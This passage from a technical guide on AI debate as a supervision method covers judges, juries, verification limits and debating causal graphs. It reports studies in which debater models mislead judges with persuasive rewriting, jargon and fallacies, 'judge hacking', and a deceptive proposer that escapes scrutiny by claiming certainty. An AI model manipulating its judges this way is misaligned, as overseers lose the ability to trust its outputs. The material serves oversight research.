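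Length may matter less than it seems, though the evidence is weak and indirect. Xu and colleagues instructed models in group discussions to be more or less extraverted. The extraverted models wrote longer justifications, but their answers did not consistently prevail more often. A judge who reads both sides from outside the discussion may react differently.

The best word limit depends on what the debaters need to show. A hundred words may be enough to name a failing input, but not to derive a mathematical bound. The tester can exclude quotations and test inputs from the count, and can limit the number of objections so that a critic cannot hide one good point among ten weak ones. The word limit is too tight if critics state correct objections but have no room to prove them. It is too loose if, on labelled outputs, the judge sides with the longer argument even when it is wrong.

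### Questions from the judge

A judge can read without asking questions, ask them between rounds, or ask once at the end. Questions matter most in consultancy, where nobody else will bring up what the consultant leaves out. In debate, the opponent should bring up omissions, which may be why Khan and colleagues found that questions made no difference to human judges.

Questions can also do harm by revealing what the judge thinks. The models in the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues changed sides to suit a description of the judge, and debaters may adapt their arguments to a leading question in the same way. It is safer to ask for a specific piece of evidence and let both sides answer. The tester should allow questions if the judge, when explaining wrong verdicts, often mentions a missing fact that a debater could have supplied, and can drop the questions if the answers rarely affect the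 verdict.

The judge should also be able to leave a case undecided, because a forced verdict would hide a stalemate. Michael and colleagues point out that debates on some questions may end this way because the best arguments on both sides are too complex for the judge to follow.

### Rules for a first trial

These defaults suit checking a finished output. Because the choices interact, the tester should record them all and change one at a time.

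| Choice | Default | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sides | The critic may agree or object, and knows nothing about the judge's views. | A free critic helped three of five pairings in the tests by Elasky and colleagues. Models told about the judge often chose the judge's side. |
| Order | The critic speaks after seeing the output. Any later statements are simultaneous, and the judge reads them in both orders. | The advantage of speaking second is plausible but not cleanly shown. Swapping the order changed 18% of single jurors' verdicts in D3. |
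| Rounds | One critique. Add a fixed second round only if it improves verdicts in the pilot. | Rebuttals added nothing measurable for finished outputs, and extra rounds in D3 gained 1.2 points. |
| Evidence | Software checks quotations and runs tests. The judge sees everything else labelled as unverified. | Verified quotations worked well when the source was hidden. The case for running tests rests on individual transcripts. |
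| Length | At most 200 words and three objections, not counting quotations and test inputs. | The word limit is a convention, and the limit on objections is a precaution. |
| Questions | None from an AI judge. A person may ask one, and both sides answer. | Khan and colleagues found no benefit from questions in debate. |

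## Choosing and testing the judge

The verdict in a debate depends on who is judging as well as on the rules, which control what the judge sees. A judge can help even when it is no more capable than the debaters. Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026) had models argue about contracts for two rounds, with and without a judge at the end, in *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*. Adding the judge improved accuracy in all three setups that used the same model for every role. Choosing between a human and an AI judge is harder, because they make different kinds of mistakes.

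### People and models compared

In 2024, Khan and colleagues hid the evidence from the judge, and human judges beat AI judges under every protocol. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a larger comparison in which neither the judge nor the debaters had a source text. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the policy constrained an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research.

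Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements, and the judge chose between the statements before and after the debate. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The study collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from models.

People who read a debate improved their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Accuracy barely changed among people who questioned a single consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. With groups this small, the final gap of 9 points could easily be chance. The debate group also started below 50%, so random guessing would have raised its accuracy by almost 9 points on average. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that these judges became reliable.

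AI judges gave mixed results. These are the scores of models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes (p = 0.044) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No (p = 0.068) |
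| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes (p < 0.01) |

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a promising aid for people and a doubtful one for weaker models. But final scores also matter when choosing a judge. Claude Sonnet 4 was still 21 points more accurate after its decline than people were after their improvement. The relevant facts were probably in the larger models' training data, so a debate gave them less new information. They would lose that advantage on questions whose answers are not in the training data, which are the questions supervision by debate is meant for.

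People who were more confident in their verdicts were right more often. About 61% of those who read a debate, including some who later discussed it in groups, chose the right statement, compared with 74% of those who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and kept just 28% of the verdicts. A tester can therefore send low-confidence verdicts to a second judge, after checking that the first judge is also right more often when it is more confident. This may not be true of an AI judge, such as the one that accepted a faulty program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

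### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds about whether a claim was true, citing sources, and the judge could question both. In the consultancies, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. The table shows accuracy before and after:

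| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |

Both groups gained about 7 points from debates. Debate's lead over consultancy was statistically significant for the mainstream group but not for the sceptics (p = 0.2). Much of the lead came from consultants talking judges out of correct answers, which an opponent would have defended in a debate. In 140 sessions, the consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, and the judge gave it up in about half of them.

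Debate also left the judges less overconfident than consultancy did, though still overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a judge gives an answer and the truth (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than always saying 50%.

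With debates, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without personas. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about the climate, but only with AI judges, so the human results cover a single subject.

Giving a judge a persona does not reliably improve it. When Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold a false general belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The instructions were to answer from the assigned perspective but revise it if they heard strong reasons, so some of the failures may reflect a model staying in character rather than failing to follow the argument.

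### Arguments written to sway the judge

A judge with no prior opinion can still respond to how an argument sounds. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used four detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each of the 369 judges read one debate and relied on the debaters for the facts.

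In most of the debates, a model had rewritten one side's arguments in one of four ways: making them longer, adding technical or legal jargon, including logical fallacies, or arranging the material to exploit anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one hears first. The experimenters applied each method sometimes to the culprit's side and sometimes to the innocent suspect's, so they could separate its effect from the effect of being right.

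The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Switching the manipulation from one side to the other changed the vote by about 17 points, and the 8.6 figure is half of that difference. The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of their effect may have been legitimate.

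Two features of the design probably made the effect larger. Liu and colleagues first showed every rewritten debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they had it rewritten again. Ordinary wordiness or jargon that hadn't been selected this way would probably have less effect. The researchers also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so nobody could point out a fallacy or explain the jargon, as a real opponent could. But training a debater to win would involve a similar selection for what sways the judge, which is one way judge hacking could develop.

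Only 30% of the judges could identify the manipulated side afterwards. Those who could had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but they answered the question after voting and may simply have described the side they had rejected as biased. Judges who wrote that physical evidence had decided the matter were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is also only a correlation, but asking a judge to name the decisive piece of evidence takes little effort.

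Judges were much more accurate when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). But that side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the gap could mean that the stories where it spoke first were easier. The result therefore may not contradict the 2025 experiment with an AI judge, in which second speakers had an advantage.

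### When the judge can check only a few claims

Checking facts seems an obvious defence against persuasive falsehoods, but a small number of checks can do harm. In the online experiment on limited verification mentioned earlier, from April 2026, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one honest and one dishonest, debated 106 questions about three invented continents. The judge could not read the descriptions of these continents, but it could ask another model whether the text supported a particular assertion. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

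| Judge | No checks | One | Two | Five | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

A single check raised the larger judge's wrong verdicts from 6 to 28 in 318 debates. About 60% of the new mistakes occurred because the checking model rejected something the honest debater had said. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and mentioned no dispute. The checking model should have answered that the text did not address the point, but it answered no, and the honest side lost credit.

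About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes had a different cause. The judge picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater to check, and after the check confirmed it, trusted the rest of that debater's case. A better checking model would fix the problem with the iron penalty, but not this one. The experiment was small, and the column for twenty checks covers only 39 debates. Still, the larger judge's results suggest that a few badly chosen checks can be worse than none, while thorough checking helps.

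People can make a related mistake. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants could have scored 75% by accepting every answer without research. They finished at 74%, or 73% if they also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4.

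The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as a sign that it was right. Nobody argued against GPT-4 in this experiment, and a critic might have pointed people to the contradicting evidence. But in an earlier trial with GPT-3.5, people who saw one argument for each answer reached 73% accuracy, no better than the model's 75%.

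A judge that can check only a few claims should choose ones that the debaters dispute and that would change the verdict if false. It should treat a search that finds no error as only weak evidence that a claim is true, unless the search would probably have found an error if there were one.

### Juries

A single judge's weaknesses are easier to exploit than those of a varied group. In the talk abstract *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debaters can steer a dispute towards the judge's blind spots, and proposes juries as a partial remedy. If three jurors have different blind spots, an argument that exploits one juror's blind spot wins one vote and loses two, but if all three share that blind spot, it wins every vote.

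A jury whose members share biases can do worse than a single judge. Suppose each juror is right 60% of the time, and their errors are otherwise independent. A majority of nine is then right 73% of the time. If a manipulation like the one in the detective experiment lowers each juror's accuracy by 8.6 points, to 51.4%, the majority is right only about 53% of the time, a drop of about 20 points. Voudouris makes the general point that combining votes can amplify an error the jurors share.

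Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. For human judges, they regrouped individual verdicts into small juries and counted the votes either equally or in proportion to each juror's confidence. In a weighted vote, one juror with a confidence of 90 outweighs two with 40 each. Majority votes improved from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and weighted votes from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both).

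Most of that improvement came from the debate, because individual jurors were already right about 61% of the time after reading it. The majority vote raised this by about one point and the weighted vote by about four. The percentages imply 72 juries, so the weighted vote beat the simple majority by a net two cases, which doesn't establish that weighting is better. When groups of people discussed the debate instead, their accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

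No type of AI jury gained significantly from the whole process of debate and group decision. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% under a majority vote and from 52.5% to 55.3% under a weighted vote. Requiring the copies to discuss the case and reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Juries of seven did no better than juries of three.

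The design explains part of this failure. The experimenters instructed some copies to believe a true general statement and others to believe a false one, and in half of the juries the copies given the false statement had a majority of one. A vote can hardly correct an error that most of the voters share. The result is therefore better evidence about juries in which most members share a bias than about juries whose members make different mistakes.

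Jurors in the minority were more likely to switch to the right answer, and less likely to abandon it, when the jury mixed different models. In juries of seven copies of one model, a minority juror with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while one with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In mixed juries the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion raised the average accuracy of mixed seven-member juries from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). But their members had scored 61.3% before the debate, so the gain over the whole process was only 3 points. The mixed juries also varied the jurors' personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

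*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested juries on an easier task. Sixteen small open models, given the correct answers, judged whether other models had answered questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning correctly. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. Of the ten possible juries of three drawn from the five best judges, the most accurate scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points higher. The top judges shared most of their mistakes, so a majority vote could correct few of them.

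Laddha and colleagues also had three judges criticise one another's verdicts for up to five rounds, a form of group discussion they call debate. No group beat its strongest member working alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for a single copy, and the best group of different models fell 3.3 points short of its strongest member. These judges mostly compared an answer with an answer key, so the results may not carry over to judges that assess an argument without a key.

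These experiments show more clearly that shared errors are a problem, as the theory predicts, than that varied juries help. Carro and colleagues did not test a vote among different AI models, the arrangement that follows most directly from the theory. For now, a sensible default is one good judge. As with extra critics, the tester can add more judges if they catch mistakes that the first one misses, but should not force them to agree.

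### Choosing and instructing an AI judge

A judge that does well on one subject may do badly on another. In the tests by Laddha and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, giving one-word verdicts, was right 95.9% of the time on mathematics and 58.7% on general reasoning. The best amount of reasoning varied too. On mathematics, most judges did better with a one-word verdict than with a long explanation. On WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B scored 71.4% with one word and 94.6% when it could reason first. The tester should therefore try both formats on the actual task.

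Telling a judge to be strict or lenient can greatly change its errors. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to be lenient lowered its score from 86.8% to 76.6%, apparently because it began to accept wrong answers that showed a reasonable attempt. Telling Phi-4-mini to be strict lowered its score from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned at length, because it began to reject correct answers. Neither instruction had much effect on Qwen3-14B when it gave quick verdicts. Telling a judge to be strict therefore won't necessarily reduce false acceptances without making it reject too many correct answers.

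More specific instructions are easier to follow and test. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge had to assess the proposer's original solution, ignore persuasive language, and reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it. The instructions included a warning that the proposer might cite nonexistent results. The rule about unproved results gives the judge something definite to look for. An instruction to ignore persuasive language may do little, since people and models often fail to notice what persuaded them.

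### A test for the judge

The pilot described earlier measures whether a debate helps on ordinary outputs. Testing the judge also requires measuring how well it handles arguments designed to mislead it, and the same labelled outputs are enough for this.

1. Record the judge's verdict and confidence before it reads any argument, using a fresh copy of an AI judge or a different group of people if an early verdict might influence the later one.
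2. Run ordinary debates and count false acceptances and false rejections separately. Compare the result with accepting everything, which is the same as deferring to the proposer.
3. Show the judge the same simultaneous statements in both orders, and count how many individual verdicts change.
4. For each wrong output, have a strong model write several defences and keep the most convincing one. For each right output, do the same with attacks. Let the other side reply to the version the judge will see.
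5. If the judge can check facts, include debates in which the misleading side makes many true but irrelevant claims.

In step 4, a separate model can pick the most convincing version, as in the detective experiment. Picking the version that works best on a copy of the judge makes the test harder and more like facing a debater that has learned the judge's habits.

Suppose a judge reviews 60 right and 60 wrong outputs with these results:

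| Condition | False acceptances | False rejections | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| Ordinary debate | 12 | 8 | 83% |
| Same debates, order reversed | 14 | 7 | 83% |
| Persuasive misleading arguments | 27 | 15 | 65% |

This judge gains 10 points from ordinary debates, so it would be useful for catching honest mistakes. It does worse when it hears persuasive misleading arguments than it would alone, so it should not supervise a model that might be trying to deceive it. Its overall accuracy is the same in both speaking orders, but many verdicts could still change with the order and cancel out, so the tester has to compare them case by case.

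A judge that accepts none of 60 wrong outputs could still have a false-acceptance rate of almost 5% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 wrong outputs with no false acceptances.

Even a large sample tests the judge only on the kinds of cases it contains. The UK AI Security Institute's online post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes the questions people normally receive from the questions trained debaters steer them toward. A judge might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but that low error rate gives no protection if debaters learn to steer every dispute to a question in that 1%.

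The post suggests letting the critic overwrite the judge's answers on a small, agreed share of questions. With ideal debaters, the proposer could then win only with an argument that survives that many errors. A reader objected that the critic could use its whole allowance on the few questions that matter to a particular claim, which would defeat sound arguments too. The right allowance is also unknown in advance. The reply to a question about this was that teams of experts with more time could estimate the judge's error rate on some questions.

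Testers can use the same approach without the new rule. The claims on which real debates end are recorded, so testers can regularly sample them, have experts label the sample, and measure the judge's two error rates. If these rates are much higher than in the original test, the debaters are leading the judge towards questions it handles badly.

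## From single answers to structured outputs

The tests so far measure how well a judge decides single claims. A graph contains many claims, and a judge who decides most of them correctly can still approve a faulty graph. If a proposer gets each arrow right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets a whole graph of 20 arrows right only 36% of the time. Checking a few arrows at random is a weak safeguard because every arrow has to be right.

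A single verdict on the whole graph also gives the proposer little help in fixing it. A rejection could mean one reversed arrow or ten invented ones. Even an error count can fail to show what kind of errors occurred, as Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) found in *LegalHalluLens*, a study of models that extract clauses from commercial contracts. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B both got the content wrong in about 52% of the clauses they correctly detected, but GPT-5.2 more often added conditions that were not in the contract, while Qwen3-32B more often left out conditions that were. Reviewers can overlook a missing condition more easily than an added one, which they can check against the contract and strike out.

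### Missing parts

Ten variables form 45 pairs. If the proposer draws a graph with 12 arrows, it also implies that the other 33 pairs have no direct link. A judge who examines only the 12 arrows will never find a missing arrow.

AI judges are particularly bad at noticing omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested them on clinical notes like those AI models write from recorded consultations. The judge separately scored a correct note and a copy with one planted error. Across eight judge designs, the flawed copy got the lower score in 79 to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, this fell to 50 to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the judge to check for completeness, or asking it eight times, did not make it usable for finding omissions.

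Listing the facts in the consultation and then checking the note for each one improved detection. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the correct notes. Another, which did everything in one call, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, while the best ordinary scoring judge had flagged 8.3% and 6.5%. Both versions still missed most omissions, especially when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another.

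*AbsenceBench* (2025) suggests a similar remedy, since models found missing text much more easily when a placeholder marked each gap. Nobody knows in advance where the gaps in a clinical note are, but a program can list every pair of variables in a graph and write "no direct link" beside those without an arrow. The proposer then has to defend the missing arrows too, and the critic can challenge each one.

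### One link, three variables or the whole graph

The tester has to choose how much of the graph each debate covers. A single pair of variables is the simplest unit, but it may not give the judge enough information. *Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of smoking, which damages the lungs and so causes respiratory disease. An expert who sees only "smoking" and "respiratory disease" would reasonably draw an arrow between them. If lung damage is also in the graph, that arrow is wrong, because the effect passes through lung damage.

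This happens even if the expert knows everything about the subject. For each variable, the expert draws an arrow to everything it affects, directly or indirectly, so the number of extra arrows is

sum over all variables of (variables affected at all − variables affected directly)

In a chain of five variables, where each directly affects only the next, the true graph has 4 arrows. The expert would draw 10, and 6 of them would be wrong. The causal order, which places every cause before its effects, would still be right. Pairwise answers are therefore enough if the user needs only the order.

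Vashishtha and colleagues instead asked models about three variables at a time and told them to avoid loops. Each pair appeared with several different third variables, and the majority answer decided the arrow. On a medical graph with 20 variables, GPT-3.5-turbo's answers about single pairs produced 177 missing, extra or reversed arrows and more than 3,000 loops. With three variables at a time, there were 28 such errors and no loops in the final graph.

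The extra variable may not explain all of the improvement. The three-variable method also used GPT-4 to settle tied votes, collected up to 18 votes per pair instead of one, and used a program to remove any remaining loops. The instruction to avoid loops can't explain much, since only 2 of the 27 possible sets of answers about three variables form a loop. Giving the model the names of all the variables, worked examples and room to reason also helped when it judged one pair at a time. With these additions, the pairwise method made 27 errors on a COVID-19 graph and 26 on an Alzheimer's disease graph, compared with 30 and 28 for the three-variable method. On the 20-variable graph, though, it still left 138 errors and hundreds of loops. These models are now old, so the exact numbers matter less than the problem of indirect effects, which a better model cannot solve from two variable names alone.

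In a large graph, covering every set of three takes many more debates than covering every pair. The whole graph takes only one debate, but the verdict is less precise. An intermediate choice is to take one item and ask about all its links together, as *Large Language Model-Based Event Relation Extraction with Rationales* (2025) does for events in a text. For a graph with 20 variables, the options compare as follows:

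| Unit | Debates | What the judge sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each proposed arrow | One per arrow | Two variables | Missing arrows never come up |
| Each pair | 190 | Two variables | Indirect effects look direct, and verdicts can form loops |
| One variable and all its links | 20 | Up to 19 possible links | One debate has to settle many claims |
| Each set of three | 1,140 | A pair and one possible intermediate | Each pair gets 18 verdicts, which may conflict |
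| Whole graph | 1 | Everything | A rejection does not locate the fault |

Going up to four variables would take 4,845 debates, and Vashishtha and colleagues saw no noticeable gain in accuracy from it.

A reasonable default is to debate one pair of variables at a time but show the judge the full list of variables and the arrows around that pair. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. The study used GPT-5 to extract statements such as "this method is used for that task" from 100 scientific documents and compared the results with human annotations. The F1 score was 0.106 with no review, 0.143 with one general reviewer, and 0.156 with specialised reviewers who also saw the neighbouring part of the graph. The specialised reviewers could correct a statement, while the general reviewer could only accept or reject it, so the small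 difference between their scores may not come from the added context.

### Putting the verdicts back together

Separate verdicts can contradict one another even when every judge is consistent. Suppose three judges put three events from a medical record in order:

- Judge 1: fever, rash, drug.
- Judge 2: rash, drug, fever.
- Judge 3: drug, fever, rash.

Two of the three judges put the fever before the rash, two put the rash before the drug, and two put the drug before the fever. A majority vote on each pair therefore produces a loop, although no judge proposed one.

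*Beyond Pairwise* (2025) deals with this by replacing the vote with an optimisation program that searches for the most probable set of consistent answers. Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 that the fever came before the rash, 0.8 that the rash came before the drug, and 0.6 that the drug came before the fever. If we treat the answers as independent, reversing the last one removes the loop and gives a combined probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288. Reversing either of the others gives at most 0.108. The program therefore keeps the first two answers and puts the fever before the drug. Vashishtha and colleagues do something similar for causal graphs, but delete the arrows on which the votes were most divided.

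Both methods remove the least certain arrow, which may be correct. A loop shows only that at least one of its arrows is wrong. If the graph is important enough to justify the extra work, the tester can hold one more debate on the whole loop, with the evidence for each arrow included, and let the judge decide which arrow to remove.

Removing contradictions doesn't make the remaining links true. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work on clinical texts that found consistent predictions were still wrong. Causal graphs have the same problem, because reversing every arrow in a loop-free graph produces another loop-free graph.

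### What a program should check

Finding a loop takes no judgement, so there is no reason to debate whether a graph has one. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, propose checking graphs in layers, with the cheapest and most reliable method first. They work with argument graphs, in which the nodes are statements and the links show which statements support or attack which others. Their order, published in October, is:

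1. A program checks every graph for missing fields, duplicate identifiers, loops, dangling references (links to nodes that do not exist) and statements that do not appear in the source text.
2. A solver, which is a program that works out the logical consequences of the graph, checks that the whole makes sense under the graph's own rules.
3. An AI reviewer judges what remains, such as whether a link matches the meaning of the text.
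4. Two models debate the cases where the system is uncertain.
5. A person decides the cases that the debate leaves open.

For example, a text may argue for school uniforms while its graph contains an attack on that conclusion and no reply. Every node and link could be valid on its own, but the solver would find that the main claim fails. It would flag the graph for the reviewer instead of rejecting it, because the text itself may be badly argued. Bąba and Chudziak have not yet tested the solver layer.

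A program can likewise check that every arrow in a causal graph joins two variables on the agreed list, that no arrow appears twice and that there are no loops. If the variables have dates, it can also check that no cause comes after its effect. But deciding whether exercise affects mood directly or only through sleep takes evidence and argument.

To compare a program with an AI reviewer on the first layer, Bąba and Chudziak took 112 short texts with human-annotated argument graphs. They planted defects one at a time, which produced 404 faulty graphs, and had Gemini 3.7 Flash review every faulty and correct graph three times:

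| Planted defect | Graphs | Found at least once | Found all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing field | 111 | 96% | 93% |
| Duplicate identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| Dangling reference | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| Loop of supporting statements | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The reviewer missed only about six defects in all three runs, but it objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%). For 6.2% of the correct graphs, its verdict changed between identical requests. It objected more often when a graph contained an exception, which is a statement that blocks an argument. The reviewer sometimes treated the exception as support for the argument, although its instructions explained the convention.

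The program made no mistakes and took about a millisecond per graph, while the reviewer took about 2.8 seconds. The program's perfect score was guaranteed, because the planted defects were exactly the ones it checks for and it had already accepted all 112 originals. The reviewer's false alarms are more informative. If 50 of 1,000 generated graphs had such defects, a reviewer with these error rates would flag about 49 of them along with 93 correct graphs, so about two thirds of the graphs it flagged would be correct.

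The graphs had only three to ten nodes, and Bąba and Chudziak cite other work in which models became worse at such checks as graphs grew. A program does not have that problem, but it can only enforce rules that someone has written down. When Gemini filled in extra details for the 112 graphs, it never broke the rules for fields with a fixed list of permitted values. The field for the type of reasoning each argument used had no such list, and in 24 graphs Gemini entered types that do not exist in the intended classification. The program could not detect these errors.

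An earlier system by the same researchers, *CAF-Gen* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026), used one model to add detail to the argument graphs of 402 student essays and another to review the results. The reviewer accepted 34.6% of the graphs at first and 91.3% after up to five attempts. Of the problems it raised, 44.7% were structural inconsistencies or invalid links, and a program could probably have found many of these instead.

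The reviewer's acceptance was also weak evidence that the relations were right. The accepted graphs kept 99.1% of the relations that human annotators had marked, but about a third of the relations in the graphs were new. Some of these additions may be reasonable readings of the essays, but a program could have listed them all for a judge to decide on one by one.

### Debating only the uncertain links

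After the structural checks, the judge still has to decide whether each link holds. Debating every link takes a lot of compute and can replace right answers with wrong ones. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (Bąba and Chudziak, June 2026) measured both effects.

They used 80 student essays and asked, for 2,407 ordered pairs of statements, whether the first statement supported the second, attacked it or had no direct relation to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash first estimated the probability of each answer. If its confidence in the top answer was above a threshold, that answer stood. Otherwise, two copies of the model defended the two likeliest answers for two rounds, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro decided. It had instructions to choose "no relation" if neither side showed a link in the text. The macro-F1 scores below average the F1 scores for the three answers:

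| Pairs debated | Share of pairs | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.562 |
| Confidence up to 0.60 | 12% | 0.583 |
| Confidence up to 0.70 | 14% | 0.585 |
| Confidence up to 0.75 | 48% | 0.571 |
| All | 100% | 0.561 |

With the threshold at 0.70, debate corrected 84 answers and spoiled 48. When the models debated every pair, it corrected 249 and spoiled 236. By subtraction, the debates on the more confident answers corrected about 165 and spoiled about 188. Bąba and Chudziak suggest that when the first answer was right, the opposing debater could still make a plausible case and mislead the judge.

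The evidence that debate itself helped is weaker than it looks from the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.578 on its own, and nobody tested whether the difference of 0.007 could be due to chance. Bąba and Chudziak also chose the threshold after seeing the results on the same essays, which tends to inflate the best setting's score. The debated pairs went to a stronger model than the one that gave the first answers. The study did not test having Gemini 2.5 Pro decide only the uncertain pairs, without a debate, which might have worked just as well.

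The finding that debate does not help with confident answers is more secure, and it fits the earlier evidence that discussion can turn right answers into wrong ones. But 0.70 is not a reliable threshold for other models. Raising it to 0.75 more than tripled the number of debates because this model gave many answers a confidence between those two values, and another model will spread its confidence differently. On a labelled sample, the tester can group the answers by confidence, count how many debate corrects and how many it makes wrong in each group, and use debate only for the groups where it corrects more. The tester then needs to check the threshold on fresh examples.

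A confidence threshold will also let through any error the first model makes with high confidence. To estimate how common these errors are, the tester can have experts check a random sample of the confident answers. If the proposer might be deceptive, the tester should not use its stated confidence to choose what gets debated, since the proposer could avoid scrutiny by claiming to be certain.

Other systems use different triggers for debate. Bykampadi and colleagues send items with a confidence below 0.7 to a vote among three models and hold a debate only if the votes conflict. *LLM-INSTRUCT at UZH Shared Task 2026* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a contest to label paragraphs of UN and UNESCO resolutions and the relations between them. A program narrowed the 141 permitted labels to a shortlist. Three models then debated the uncertain paragraphs, choosing only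 from that shortlist, and another program checked the final format. Neither team measured how much the debates contributed.

### Debate over extracted records

The contract study by Yadav and Gurugubelli shows which errors debate may remove from another kind of structured output. The model Gemma 4 had to decide which of 41 types of clause each of 120 contracts contained, and extract those clauses. A critic then challenged each decision with questions suited to the type of clause, such as whether the extract for an obligation had kept all the exceptions. A defender could answer only with quotations from the contract. Another copy of the model searched the contract independently, and a judge decided.

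The judge could add a clause only if the independent search had found it and the debaters agreed, and it could not delete a clause that the search had confirmed. Yadav and Gurugubelli chose these rules because the models they had tested earlier often invented clauses.

| | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented clauses | 524 | 287 |
| Real clauses missed | 15.8% | 14.4% |
| Clauses found but with wrong content | 642 | 641 |

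The procedure removed almost half of the invented clauses without missing more real ones, but it hardly changed the number of clauses with wrong content. Yadav and Gurugubelli suggest that the critic shared the extractor's assumptions because the same model played every role. If a model tends to give liability caps as $5 million, a second copy may accept that figure too. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* describes a similar limit in a benchmark of other checking methods, where voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but did not repair them.

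The experiment was a single run with one model, and another AI model judged whether the content was right. It also did not separate the effect of the debate from the effects of the independent search and the rules for adding and deleting, so the search alone might have removed many of the invented clauses. Someone adapting the procedure to a graph should test it with and without the debate, and separately count invented links, missing links, and links with the wrong direction or label.

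## Auditing an existing causal graph edge by edge

Many causal graphs come from statistical algorithms that work out which arrows could explain the correlations in a table of observations. These graphs need an audit because the data often don't determine which way an arrow points.

Suppose exercise affects sleep and sleep affects mood. Exercise and mood will then be correlated, but the correlation disappears among people who sleep equally well. The same pattern appears if mood affects sleep and sleep affects exercise, or if sleep affects both exercise and mood. An algorithm that uses only which correlations disappear cannot distinguish these three graphs, so it draws lines without arrowheads.

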